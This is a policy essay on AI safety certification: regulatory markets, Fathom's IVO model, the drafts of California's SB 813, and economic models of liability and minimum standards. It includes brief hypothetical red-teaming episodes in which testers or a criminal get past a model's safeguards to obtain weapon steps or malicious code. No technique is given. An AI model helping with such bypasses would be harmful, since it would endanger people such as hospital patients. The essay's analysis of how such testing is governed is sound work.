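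This leaves government with less control over the threshold than it would have in a regulatory market. Ball wants the commission to judge whether an applicant has the technical ability to certify developers, but not to have broad power to write rules. The law would direct the private bodies to focus on physical injury and property loss and call for an "elevated standard of care", but they would decide what that involves. Ball suggests that lawmakers could set specific targets later, such as a number of harmful incidents, once they have data from real use.

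Fathom has changed its plan more than once. An early version called for state attorneys general to license private bodies, which would certify that developers followed "best practices". No public authority would have set the outcomes those bodies had to achieve. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* adds this step by having a state or federal government set goals for safety and levels of risk. The government then authorizes independent verification organizations (IVOs), which write the technical criteria for judging whether a company has met the goals. Certification is voluntary, but the state can offer legal protection to encourage companies to apply. Connecticut's pilot follows this outline.

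By June 2026, Fathom no longer wanted participation to be voluntary for all risks. It now argues that verification should be mandatory for the gravest risks, including cyberattacks, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control and AI systems that improve themselves. It would keep the voluntary scheme for other harms to people and property.

### Who decides how safe is safe enough

| Proposal | Must developers take part? | What government decides | What the private body decides |
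|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets | Yes | The outcome, and whether a regulator's methods achieve it | Requirements, tests and pass marks |
| Ball's private governance | No | The kinds of harm to prevent, and whether a body is fit to certify; specific targets later, if at all | The standard of care, tests and pass marks |
| Fathom's IVO model | At first no; since June 2026, yes for catastrophic risks | The outcome, including levels of risk | Technical criteria, tests and pass marks |

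On paper, Hadfield and Clark's plan and Fathom's both let government decide how safe is safe enough. Fathom places great importance on this and criticizes a 2026 OpenAI proposal under which CAISI, the federal testing center, would set only audit methods. It prefers the draft Great American AI Act and Anthropic's plan, which would have CAISI set safety outcomes. Fathom says outcome standards are better because they "fix what 'safe enough' means, rather than only how to measure it".

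For self-driving cars, government can decide how safe is safe enough and leave a private regulator to decide how to get there. Suppose government allows five injury crashes per million miles. A private regulator approves cars using its own simulator, and over the next year those cars drive 200 million miles and have 1,400 injury crashes. That is seven per million, so the regulator approved cars it should have rejected. Officials can tell this from the crash rate without understanding the simulator.

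### An outcome that has never happened

Suppose the required outcome is that each developer has no more than a one-in-1,000 chance per year of contributing to a biological attack with mass casualties. No such attack has happened, so the count is zero whether a certifier is strict or careless, and officials cannot use it to tell the two apart.

Waiting for more data would not help much. If each developer has a chance *p* of an attack each year, the chance of seeing none in *n* developer-years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If ten developers went five years without an attack, those 50 developer-years would rule out only a yearly risk above about 6 percent per developer, at the usual 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a risk above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 developer-years, or 300 years with ten developers. These figures hold only if the risk stays the same while the models change.

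Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. They propose that government convene experts to license companies that attack models to find their weaknesses. A company would qualify only if its testing justified "high confidence" that state-of-the-art attackers could not use a model to make terrorists and other non-state groups better at producing certain toxins. The experts would define "high confidence" and "state-of-the-art", and would add more detailed requirements or metrics as they learned more.

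This is a sensible way to begin, but it is no longer a judgment of outcomes. The experts would be judging tests, and the principle leaves at least four questions about those tests open:

- How skilled is the person the model must not help, and what could that person do without it?
- How much time and money do the testers have to get past the model's safeguards?
- How much improvement counts as real help?
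- How many successful attacks can a model allow and still pass?

Each answer can change the result. Pellworth, an invented rival of Northgate, has five specialists spend two weeks trying to defeat Lark-3's safeguards, and fails any model that gives complete instructions for one dangerous step. A specialist gets those instructions on the ninth day, so Lark-3 fails at Pellworth after passing at Northgate. Both certifiers can honestly claim to pursue the outcome the state set, that models should give no real help to people trying to make biological weapons, but Larkfield will naturally take its business to Northgate.

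If the state licenses both, it has chosen what the threshold covers and left everything else to the certifiers. It could refuse to license Northgate because Northgate's volunteers were too unskilled. Hadfield and Clark allow for such refusals. In their facial recognition example, one country rejects a private regulator because it lacks confidence in that regulator's panels of human reviewers. The state would then have set part of the threshold, but only by judging the method, which it should not have had to do if it was setting outcomes. The expert group would also base its first decisions on submissions from the first companies to apply, so even an active group would start from levels that private companies had proposed.

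A government can keep more control by setting a number for something it can measure now. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard for generative AI services that does this. Developers must build one bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and another of at least 500 that it should not refuse. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions in the first bank and no more than 5 percent of those in the second. A private certifier applying that standard would have little to decide.

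But a refusal rate does not measure harm. If a model answers one in twenty forbidden questions, someone who asks twenty has about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer, assuming the attempts are independent. That answer might be useless, or it might supply the missing step in building a weapon. A government that sets a required refusal rate also chooses the test, so it faces the same danger as a legislature that writes a virology exam into law.

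Fathom's *Behind the Scenes of an Independent Verification Organization (IVO)* describes how Fathom and the research lab Transluce rehearsed the IVO process with outside experts. Participants discussed two easier cases, models that write insecure code and models that produce material encouraging self-harm. Both problems are common enough for an evaluator to count, so a government could set a level and check whether certified models met it. This approach would work much less well for the catastrophes where Fathom wants verification to be mandatory.

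### The argument for private thresholds

Supporters of private thresholds can reply that somebody has to choose the tests, and that private experts will choose them better than officials will.

Ball starts from the premise that rules in statute go out of date quickly. Ball's best example is laws that identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them. Developers later found that they could greatly improve a model with heavy additional training after the main run. Ball argues that many of these thresholds would have missed the resulting "reasoning" models, although the models were plainly at the frontier. This is a good reason to keep test scores and technical definitions out of statutes.

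The slowness of legislatures is a weaker reason to let a private body set the thresholds, because a legislature can instead impose a duty of reasonable care, or leave the details to an agency, as New York did in part under the RAISE Act. Legislative slowness does not settle whether a certifier or an agency should set them.

The argument therefore also depends on private experts updating their thresholds faster than an agency would. AIUC's quarterly revisions support this assumption, but ISO/IEC 42001 is evidence against it. Hadfield and Clark themselves complain that standards bodies have responded to AI with procedures for managing risk and have not worked out how to measure it. They also report that China's state-authorized standards body moved quickly to fairly concrete requirements. This suggests that public control does not always cause delay, although a one-party government faces fewer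 constraints than a democratic one.

Fast revision can also make a threshold easier to weaken. If several large customers were about to fail, Northgate could relax its limit from 10 points to 15 within a week and call the change an improvement in method. An agency that had to publish a proposal and take comments could not do this so quietly. Frequent revision is valuable only if someone outside the certifier checks whether each change improves the test.

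The last premise is that competition improves the methods. Hadfield and Clark contrast the billions that investors put into AI with the very little spent on tools for governing it. If government required developers to buy regulatory services, they argue, investors would fund better tests, and safety researchers would leave AI companies to found firms that sell them. This is plausible, and a public agency would struggle to attract the same money. Government could also let several methods run side by side and learn from the differences.

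However, the plan depends on the licence to keep quality constant while firms compete on price. Crash figures would expose a lax regulator of self-driving cars, but lax certification on biological weapons would probably not show up in any figures, so a certifier could win customers by testing less and still keep its licence.

There may also be too few developers for real competition among private regulators. Clark and Hadfield warned that a field with only two or three companies would struggle to support several regulators. They see an advantage in that government could oversee five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, but frontier AI has only a handful of companies, so officials might have to supervise more certifiers than developers.

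Demand for independent assurance has not yet appeared on its own. Panelists at Fathom's February workshop thought companies did not yet want it strongly enough, and venture capitalists were hesitant to invest in a market that had not shown it could grow. A legal requirement would create customers immediately. It would also extend certification to catastrophic risks, for which nobody can check a certifier's record against events. Fathom acknowledges that a competitive marketplace suits voluntary certification better than mandatory verification.

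## What a certificate is worth in court

A legislature can encourage developers to seek certification without requiring it by offering protection from lawsuits in return. That protection can range from almost complete to little more than permission to mention the certificate at trial. Successive drafts of California's SB 813 covered most of that range in under eighteen months.

### One patient, four rules

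Suppose Northgate, the invented certifier, has also certified Lark-3 against cyber misuse. In April, Larkfield's engineers discover a simple trick that gets Lark-3 to write malicious code despite its safety filter. Managers put off the repair until July to avoid delaying a new product. In June, a criminal uses the trick to write a program that locks a hospital's computers. Because doctors there cannot see the records of a patient, Ruth Calder, they give her a drug that damages her kidneys. Her care will cost $2 million.

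Calder sues Larkfield for negligence. She has to persuade a jury that Larkfield owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused her injury, and that she suffered losses. Causation may be the hardest part, because Larkfield will blame the criminal and the hospital. A certificate has little bearing on causation and is relevant mainly to whether Larkfield took reasonable care. Calder's best evidence on that question is the decision in April to delay the repair.

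Immunity would end the case early. Larkfield would prove that the certificate was valid on the day of the injury, and Calder would lose unless an exception applied. If the only exception were for intentional misconduct, the April decision would probably not help her, since putting off a repair is careless, perhaps reckless, but not obviously intentional misconduct.

Under a rebuttable presumption, the court starts by assuming that Larkfield took reasonable care, and Calder has to produce evidence that it did not. A plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness, so this changes less than it seems to. If any believable evidence can overcome the presumption, the April decision is enough, and the trial goes on as usual. If Calder needs unusually strong evidence, the certificate protects Larkfield much more. The presumption would hurt her most if she had no internal documents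 and could only ask the jury to infer carelessness from what happened.

If the certificate is relevant but not conclusive, the jury hears about it and the April decision. Larkfield's lawyers say an independent expert passed the model. Calder's lawyers reply that Northgate never tried the trick and issued the certificate before anyone at Larkfield knew of it. The jury decides how much weight to give each point.

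Finally, the law may give the certificate no special effect. Larkfield can still try to use it, but must satisfy the judge under the ordinary rules of evidence, perhaps by bringing Northgate's testers to court for questioning. The Consumer Attorneys of California, an association of trial lawyers, relied on those rules in a letter opposing an early version of SB 813, arguing that courts can already consider whether a company followed industry standards. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) quotes the letter. A clause making a certificate "relevant" may therefore lead to much the same trial as a law that doesn't mention certificates.

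| Legal effect | What Larkfield gains from the certificate | What Calder must prove about Larkfield's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | A complete defense, once it proves the certificate was valid | Intentional misconduct, if the law makes that exception |
| Rebuttable presumption | A starting assumption that it took reasonable care | Lack of reasonable care, with enough evidence to displace the assumption |
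| Relevant but not conclusive | Evidence the jury may weigh | Lack of reasonable care |
| None | Evidence only if the judge admits it under ordinary rules | Lack of reasonable care |

### SB 813 from shield to evidence

Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, a certificate would have given an AI developer a defense against claims for personal injury or property damage, except claims of intentional misconduct. The bill would have required the attorney general to designate private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs), to certify developers. The original February version was about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records, but the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the whole text, according to the bill history published by CalMatters.

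The California Senate Judiciary Committee called this "near total immunity" and pointed out that it would protect more than developers. In its example, a company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian, and the family can recover nothing from the company or the software's developer. The state could revoke the certifier's designation, but that would not compensate the family. The defense also required only that the model be certified when the injury happened, even if the certifier had never examined the danger that caused it.

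The attorney general would have had little control over the certifiers. The bill required the attorney general to designate at least one and barred the attorney general from modifying a certifier's plan. Each certifier would have audited its own independence from industry. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, told the committee that probably only a handful of organizations could qualify, and that it was one of them.

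McNerney agreed in April to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) sets out the May version, which would presume that a developer had exercised reasonable care if its model had MRO certification at the time of the injury. A plaintiff could overcome this with "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption". It is unclear whether that evidence had to outweigh the presumption or only conflict with it. In Calder's case, the second reading would make the certificate nearly worthless to Larkfield once she produced the April decision.

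The May version was also narrower in two ways. It protected only developers, so the pedestrian's family could have brought an ordinary lawsuit against the company that ran the cars. And because it presumed only that a developer had taken reasonable care, it would not have protected developers against claims that do not depend on carelessness, such as some claims over defective products.

The Appropriations Committee held the bill on May 23, 2025. It came back in January 2026 without the presumption, so the bill no longer specified what a certificate was worth in court. A new state commission would designate the private bodies, now called IVOs, which would still certify models and withdraw certificates, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. Each applicant had to propose its own definition of acceptable risk, with measurable targets, and the commission could not modify the plan,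 so private bodies would still have set the threshold.

TechNet, a technology trade association, had opposed the version with immunity. It now objected, among other things, that the verification framework "lacks clear incentives". That complaint was fair, because a developer would have had to submit to a private body's standards in exchange for a certificate with no stated legal benefit. The Senate passed the bill anyway, 31 to 7.

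### The two-tier draft

The bill changed again in June 2026, so that the commission itself would have written the standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a seven-member commission with seats for industry, academia, civil society, labor, the accounting profession and the attorney general. The commission would have published two tiers of standards for each kind of AI system it chose to cover.

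A "minimum compliance standard" would have set the criteria for meeting state law's safety, security and reliability requirements. An "advanced safety standard" would have applied to systems that "substantially" exceeded those requirements, used emerging best practices and achieved demonstrable results. Ordinary auditors could have checked systems against the minimum standard, while the advanced standard was meant for IVOs, which the committee called "super-auditors".

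Under this draft, Larkfield could have hired an auditor to check Lark-3 against the minimum standard, an IVO to check it against the advanced one, or neither. For a frontier model, the minimum tier might have contained very little about safety, because the main state law it could build on was SB 53, which leaves the developer to write most of its own safety commitments. The advanced tier could have covered whether the model's risk was appropriate given its likely uses and misuses and the severity of the possible harm. That would have been an adequacy assessment against a threshold set by a public body, which no earlier version of SB 813 had offered.

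Until August, SB 813 was to take effect only if a companion bill, AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, also became law. AB 1405 would have created a state registry of AI auditors, and only auditors on it would have been allowed to apply SB 813's standards. An early version of AB 1405 also let people report auditors for misconduct.

Fathom was still the bill's sponsor. Supporters included the Omidyar Network, the Little Hoover Commission (a state oversight body), Oakland Privacy, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Alliance for Secure AI. The Alliance liked the separate tiers because they would give developers that went beyond the minimum a credible way to show it. Two other safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, would support the bill if legislators amended it. Encode wanted the legislature to appoint some of the seven commissioners, and it got the Senate and Assembly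 the power to appoint two.

TechNet opposed the draft, arguing that California's own definition of substantially exceeding compliance would add to a patchwork of state rules. The California Chamber of Commerce said it would oppose the draft unless it was amended, and doubted that seven people could judge technical standards for fields as different as medicine, finance and transport. It also asked whether the standards would go through the state's normal rulemaking process, with public notice and comment. This was a reasonable concern, because a standard the state called voluntary could still influence juries and regulators.

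The July amendments made this more likely by adding a clause that an audit under one of the commission's standards would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The clause remains in the final law. The committee listed it among changes made in response to stakeholders but did not name who had asked for it.

On August 13 the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed SB 813 "as amended to remove contingency language", in the words of its chair, Buffy Wicks (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations*, 2026). The bill could now become law even if AB 1405 did not. Eleven days later, McNerney's own amendments removed the commission and both tiers.

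The final Senate floor analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, records the change but doesn't explain it. Cost and the trade associations' opposition are both plausible explanations. Assembly fiscal staff had estimated that the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars, since the state would have to hire AI experts, turn working groups' advice into standards and keep those standards current. But neither cost nor opposition fully explains why the tiers were dropped too, since an existing agency could have published two standards without a new commission, although it would still have needed the experts.

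The bill narrowed once more before the final votes. The August 24 version still defined an audit as a check on whether an AI system met minimum safety, reliability or security requirements in state law. Two days later, the definition covered only the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could meet the new definition by examining Larkfield's procedures without testing Lark-3.

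### What California enacted

The Assembly passed the final bill 67 to 6, the Senate agreed 37 to 0, and Governor Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026. The Act creates no commission, requires no audit and sets no safety threshold. By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending or removing them. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Applicants must tell the agency which benchmarks and methods they propose to use.

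| Version | Who would set the safety threshold | Stated effect in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | MROs designated by the attorney general | Immunity, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | MROs, with state rules on what their plans must contain | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care |
| January 2026 | IVOs designated by a commission | None |
| June 2026 | The commission, in two tiers | None |
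| July 2026 | The commission, in two tiers | Relevant but not conclusive |
| Enacted, September 2026 | Nobody | Relevant but not conclusive |

Many descriptions of SB 813 are out of date. GovBuddy prints the enacted text beneath a summary describing a commission that the Act does not create. The Senate's analysis of August 30, 2026 still estimated the rebuttable presumption's cost to the courts, almost eight months after the presumption was removed from the bill. Accounts that treat the bill as dead are also wrong, since it stalled in committee in 2025 but returned in 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, accurately describes the result as a voluntary framework.

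The litigation clause leaves much for judges to decide. It makes "the fact that an audit has been performed" relevant, not the audit's result. A judge would probably let the jury hear the result too, since the fact of an audit alone is almost no evidence of care. Calder could then use a bad report against Larkfield, and Larkfield could use a good one against her.

The clause also doesn't require that an IVO carried out the audit, only that the audit followed "a standard identified under this chapter". The Act doesn't define that phrase, but it requires the agency to identify and consider existing standards when it writes its criteria for IVOs. If the agency identified ISO/IEC 42001 as one of those standards, Larkfield could tell Calder's jury that it had passed an audit under a standard identified by the state. Calder's lawyers would then have to explain to the jury that the standard lets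 a company choose its own objectives, and that the audit might not have examined malicious code at all.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, made a related objection on developers' behalf, arguing that giving undefined standards a role in lawsuits could turn voluntary audits into "a de facto expectation". Under the Act, failing to comply with a standard does not by itself create liability, and no one has to hire an auditor. But a plaintiff's lawyer might ask Larkfield's chief executive why the company's largest competitor had an audit and Larkfield did not. Some developers may buy audits mainly to avoid that question, though this incentive is much weaker than immunity.

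Anthropic supported the Act without any liability shield. It called the law a "simple but important step" and argued that audits examine internal controls, while IVOs have the expertise to assess the models themselves. This distinction is clearer in Anthropic's letter than in the litigation clause, which mentions only audits. If an IVO measured Lark-3's ability to attack hospital computers but did not examine Larkfield's internal controls, Calder and Larkfield might first have to argue over whether the IVO had performed an "audit".

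Connecticut's IVO pilot came about four months before California's Act, although the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney calls SB 813 the first such law in the nation. TechNet's letter to the California Assembly gives the Connecticut bill's number as SB 5, while other accounts give HB 5222. The pilot is limited to five IVOs, while California's Act has no such limit. This should make it easier for officials to watch each body closely, and it reduces the damage if one is careless. What a verification proves in a Connecticut lawsuit depends on whether the state gives it one of the four effects, not on the limit or the pilot's voluntary design. If the state gives it none, the pilot would be a better test of the quality of the assessments than of the value of a legal incentive.

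### When lawsuits work and when rules work better

Whether a legislature should give away protection from lawsuits depends on how much those lawsuits were doing for safety. The economist Steven Shavell set out the classic analysis in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability makes a company pay after it causes harm, so the company has a reason to prevent harm beforehand. Regulation tells the company what to do before anyone is hurt. Shavell compared them on four points:

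- **Knowledge.** Liability works better when companies understand their own risks and precautions better than regulators do.
- **Ability to pay.** Regulation works better when the harm could exceed everything a company owns, because the company cannot lose more than that.
- **Escape from suit.** Regulation works better when victims may be unable to trace the harm or prove who caused it.
- **Administrative cost.** Liability is often cheaper to run, because courts act only after harm, while regulators have to supervise careful companies as well as careless ones.

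A formula can express the second and third points. Suppose a company spends *x* on safety, which leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of causing harm *h*. The best spending level for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the cost of safety plus the expected harm. But if the company has assets worth only *y*, and victims have a chance *q* of winning in court, the company minimizes *x* + *q* *p*(*x*) × (the smaller of *h* and *y*). It spends too little on safety whenever *q* is well below one or *y* is well below *h*.

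Calder's injury is the sort of harm that liability handles fairly well. Suppose repairing flaws like the one in April would cost Larkfield $10 million a year and prevent 20 injuries of $2 million each. The repairs are worthwhile because they prevent $40 million in harm. If half the victims would win in court, the repairs save Larkfield $20 million in damages, so it makes them. If Larkfield has immunity, they save it nothing. Even a presumption that cut the victims' success rate to one in five would reduce the saving to $8 million, which is less than the repairs cost.

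Suppose that Larkfield, which is worth $10 billion, could spend $40 million a year on monitoring that cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion attack from two in 1,000 to one in 1,000. The monitoring would prevent $100 million a year in expected harm. But Larkfield can lose only $10 billion, so the monitoring would save it at most $10 million a year in expected liability, or $5 million if victims have an even chance of winning. The risk of lawsuits alone would not give Larkfield enough reason to buy the monitoring, but a mandatory duty could.

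For frontier AI, Shavell's first point supports liability for many ordinary harms, because developers know far more than officials about how their models work and fail. The point is weaker for biological attacks, since governments hold much of the knowledge about weapons and nobody has good data on how often AI would lead to an attack. The administrative point is also a weaker argument for liability here than in most industries, because a regulator would have only a few frontier developers to supervise. Trials also cost money. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations put the staff cost of one eight-hour court day at about $10,500, not including what each side pays its lawyers and experts.

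Shavell concluded that society should often use both liability and safety regulation. A second paper from the same year, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, showed formally why. Regulators do not know enough to set the right requirement for each company, and companies that may escape suit or run out of money take too little care under liability alone. A required minimum forces the least careful of these companies to take more care, and liability gives the others a reason to do more than the minimum. Shavell opposed treating compliance with regulation as an automatic defense, because companies would then do no more than regulators required.

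### Whether a shield weakens care

The California Senate Judiciary Committee made much the same argument against the March 2025 bill. It said certified developers would have little economic reason to look for new risks or exceed the certificate's requirements, and called the result a "check-the-box" approach. Companies that used certified models would even have a reason not to investigate them, since evidence that they knew of a danger might help a plaintiff prove intentional misconduct.

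A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity Action gave a more dramatic example, in which an armed AI drone accidentally brings down a passenger plane and the developer escapes liability because a private body had certified the system. The coalition said the protection would last even if the attorney general had begun to remove the certifier's designation and the certifier had begun to withdraw the certificate. This seems a fair reading, since the protection depended only on whether the system was certified at the time of the injury.

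The argument for a shield is that it would encourage developers to join. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, a commentary on the March 2025 version, argued that the bill would reward cooperation and early action and make developers' legal position more predictable. The bill also required certified developers to show "heightened care", which sounds stricter than the ordinary care that negligence law requires. If so, a developer that joined might become safer despite facing fewer lawsuits.

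This could happen, but only if the certifier required more than the developer would have done for fear of being sued, and kept its requirements current. In Calder's case, a good certificate would oblige Larkfield to report the April discovery to Northgate and repair the flaw within days. Larkfield would then have a strong reason to fix the problem even though it had less to fear from lawsuits. If Northgate checked the model only once a year, neither lawsuits nor certification would give Larkfield a reason to fix it until the next check.

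It is hard to make a liability shield attractive to developers without weakening their incentive to take care, because both effects come from reducing what they expect to pay injured people. Suppose Larkfield expects to pay $30 million a year to injured people, and certification would cost it $15 million. Immunity would save Larkfield more than certification costs, but Larkfield would then no longer save money by preventing injuries. A rule that lets the jury hear about the certificate might reduce Larkfield's expected payments by $3 million. That would preserve most of the incentive to take care, but would not be enough on its own to persuade Larkfield to get certified.

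A legislature can improve this trade by attaching conditions, such as Ball's exceptions for recklessness, deceit and gross negligence. A law could also limit the shield to the kind of harm the certifier tested for, and end it when a developer learns of a serious flaw and doesn't fix it. Calder could still sue under that last condition, while a developer that fixed its flaws promptly would keep its protection. The certifier would also have to require developers to keep searching for flaws, or the condition would reward those that avoided finding any.

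Developers may also want certification for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. The Judiciary Committee suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be incentive enough. A state could test this by buying only certified models for its own agencies, which would leave people like Calder with all their rights. The coalition opposed to the shield preferred the simpler approach of regulating AI developers like the makers of other potentially dangerous products. For catastrophic risks, Shavell's analysis supports the coalition. Because fear of lawsuits does too little to make developers guard against a $100 billion attack, relief from lawsuits is a weak reward for doing so.

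## How high to set a minimum and what a higher voluntary threshold adds

Shavell's analysis gives lawmakers a reason to set a minimum, but they still have to decide how strict to make it and whether to reward developers that exceed it. Suppose three companies sell frontier models. Each year, Larkfield has a one-in-1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe, Castell has a one-in-10,000 chance, and Dunmore has a one-in-100 chance. The combined risk is about 1.1 percent a year, and Dunmore accounts for about nine-tenths of it.

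A legal minimum of one in 1,000 would force Dunmore to improve or leave the market. If Dunmore did just enough to comply, the combined risk would fall to about 0.2 percent. Larkfield and Castell already comply, so the minimum would give them no direct reason to do more. A voluntary certificate for reaching one in 10,000 might persuade Larkfield to improve, if customers preferred certified models. But Dunmore could ignore the certificate, so the combined risk would fall only to about 1.0 percent.

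A minimum can remove the worst products, while a certificate can reward companies for doing better than the law requires. A legislature can use both, as the two-tier draft of SB 813 would have done. The minimum matters far more if one careless company creates most of the risk, but the certificate would matter more if most of the risk came from the company with the most capable model and its safeguards already exceeded the legal minimum.

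### When buyers cannot judge quality

Patients often cannot tell a good doctor from a bad one, so both can charge the same fee. In *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979), the economist Hayne Leland showed that quality tends to decline in such markets and that a minimum standard can sometimes help. The blog Healthcare Economist explains the model step by step.

Suppose a town has 100 doctors whose quality scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each can treat one patient a day. Patients will pay $12 for each point of average quality. Better doctors have better-paid alternatives, so a doctor with score *q* stays only if the fee is at least 0.1*q*² dollars. With no licensing, the 40 best doctors leave, and the market settles with the best remaining doctor scoring 60. The average score is then 30, so the fee is $360, which is exactly what a doctor scoring 60 needs to stay.

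Now the town bars doctors who score below 20. The average score rises, so the fee rises, and better doctors return until the best doctor practising scores about 76 and the fee is about $575. The total benefit, which is what patients would pay for care minus what the doctors could have earned elsewhere, rises from about $14,000 to about $18,000 a day. But if the town bars everyone below 60, fewer than 40 doctors practise and the benefit falls to about $12,000 a day, less than with no licensing.

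Leland found that when buyers know nothing about quality, some minimum is always better than none. The gain is largest when buyers care a lot about quality, price has little effect on how much they buy, and extra quality is cheap to supply.

Other economists dispute how general this is. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, assumed that suppliers have decreasing opportunity costs and found that licensing was no longer always desirable. *Regulation of charlatans in high skill professions* argues that a minimum standard lowers welfare by reducing the supply of skill, while disclosing quality raises welfare. Leland also accepted that, where certification was affordable, it would probably work better than licensing.

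With so few frontier developers, a minimum that drove one out could noticeably weaken competition. But a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who are not the developer's customers. Leland's patients pay for quality because their own health depends on it, whereas a bank that uses Lark-3 to write software has little reason to pay extra for a model that is harder to misuse for biological weapons. This strengthens the case for a minimum and weakens the case for a certificate that relies on customers to reward the developer.

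Leland also warned that an industry that sets its own minimum will probably set it too high, because existing companies gain if the standard keeps rivals out. For AI, critics more often worry that industry will set weak standards. Both worries can be right, since large developers might support demanding paperwork that a start-up cannot afford while resisting a strict limit on what their own models may do.

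### Companies already above the minimum

In the opening example, the minimum did not directly affect Castell, the safest company, but it might still change what Castell does. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, studied companies that first pay to develop quality and then compete on price. When a law forces the worse company to improve, the two products become more alike and customers can switch more easily, so the better company raises its own quality to avoid a price war. Ronnen concluded that this effect favors minimum standards, especially for safety products, because other people also benefit when someone buys a safer product.

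Ronnen's assumption of fixed costs fits AI fairly well, since Larkfield's research on preventing misuse costs about the same whether Lark-3 has a thousand users or a hundred million. But Ronnen's result also depends on how the companies compete. *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Valletti, 2000) keeps the fixed costs but has companies compete over how much to sell, and in that model a mild minimum always lowers total welfare. In *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards*, products differ in style as well as quality, and the company with the higher-quality product responds to a minimum by lowering its quality, so average quality can fall.

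AI developers cut prices to win customers, but they also sell computing capacity that they committed to long before, which is closer to Valletti's case. So we can't tell from these models whether Castell would do more or less after a law forced Dunmore to improve. For catastrophic risks, the effect on Castell may be small either way, because in all of these models it depends on customers choosing partly on quality. A legislature should probably choose a minimum based on what it would make the worst companies do, and treat any effect on the best as a bonus.

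### What makes a certificate worth having

*Certification and minimum quality standards when some consumers are uninformed* (Buehler and Schuett, 2014) compares the two designs in a model of a market with two companies, where only some buyers can observe quality. A minimum makes the products more similar, which intensifies competition and may discourage a second company from entering. A certificate leaves each company free to choose its quality, so the products can differ more and profits can be higher.

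Researchers found that companies will meet an ambitious certification standard if few buyers can judge quality for themselves. In that case, certification is better for welfare than a minimum standard because it does less to discourage companies from entering the market. If most buyers could already judge quality, they would learn little from a certificate and companies would gain little from earning one.

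Very few customers can judge how well Lark-3 resists misuse, which seems to support certification for frontier AI. The argument is good for harms that customers suffer themselves, such as an AI agent leaking their data. It is weaker for biological weapons, where something other than customer demand, such as government purchasing, would have to make a certificate valuable.

A profit-maximizing certifier may also prefer an easy threshold. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that in many settings a certifier with no competitors earns the most by revealing only whether a product exceeds some minimal standard.

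Suppose five models would be worth $20 million, $40 million, $60 million, $80 million and $100 million to buyers who knew their quality, but buyers can see only whether each model has a certificate. If the certifier passes only the best model, buyers value it at $100 million and the other four at their average of $50 million, so its developer will pay up to $50 million for the certificate. If the certifier passes every model except the worst, buyers value each certified model at $70 million and the uncertified one at $20 million. Four developers will then each pay up to $50 million, and the certifier earns up to $200 million. No stricter threshold earns as much, even though buyers learn almost nothing from this one. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, though competition has its own problems when developers choose their certifier.

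Sellers that choose their own tests can produce a similar result. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, concluded that simple pass/fail tests would probably dominate such a market, and that a public planner could improve it by raising the certification standard. This supports having government set the threshold, even when private bodies do the testing. It also suggests publishing scores, so that buyers could distinguish Lark-3, which barely passed Northgate's test, from a model that passed easily.

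A certificate also loses value as more companies earn it. In *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, Elfenbein and colleagues estimated the value of the "top rated seller" label on eBay's British site by studying changes in sellers' certification status. The label helped sellers most in categories where few others had it. If every frontier developer reached Northgate's threshold, Northgate would have to raise it to keep rewarding improvement.

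### How a weak minimum can make a product less safe

AI products often pass through two companies. Suppose Larkfield supplies Lark-3 to Tarn, an invented company that adapts it into an assistant for hospitals. A legislature might regulate only Tarn, since hospitals are where the assistant could hurt someone. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that this can leave patients with a less safe product than no regulation would.

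In the simplest version of their model, Larkfield brings the product to safety level *m*, and Tarn then raises it to a final level *s*. Safer products earn more, so revenue is *r* times *s*. Larkfield receives a share *d* of it and Tarn gets the rest. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds:

- Larkfield's profit = *drs* − *gm*²
- Tarn's profit = (1 − *d*)*rs* − *h*(*s* − *m*)²

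Let *r* be 2, the split be equal, and the cost constants *g* and *h* both be 1. Larkfield's profit is then *s* − *m*², and Tarn's is *s* − (*s* − *m*)².

**No minimum.** Tarn moves second, so we work out its choice first. Adding *x* brings Tarn *x* in revenue and costs it *x*², so it does best by adding 0.5, whatever Larkfield has done. Larkfield expects this and chooses *m* to maximize its own profit, *m* + 0.5 − *m*², which also gives 0.5. The product reaches 1.0, and each company earns 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75.

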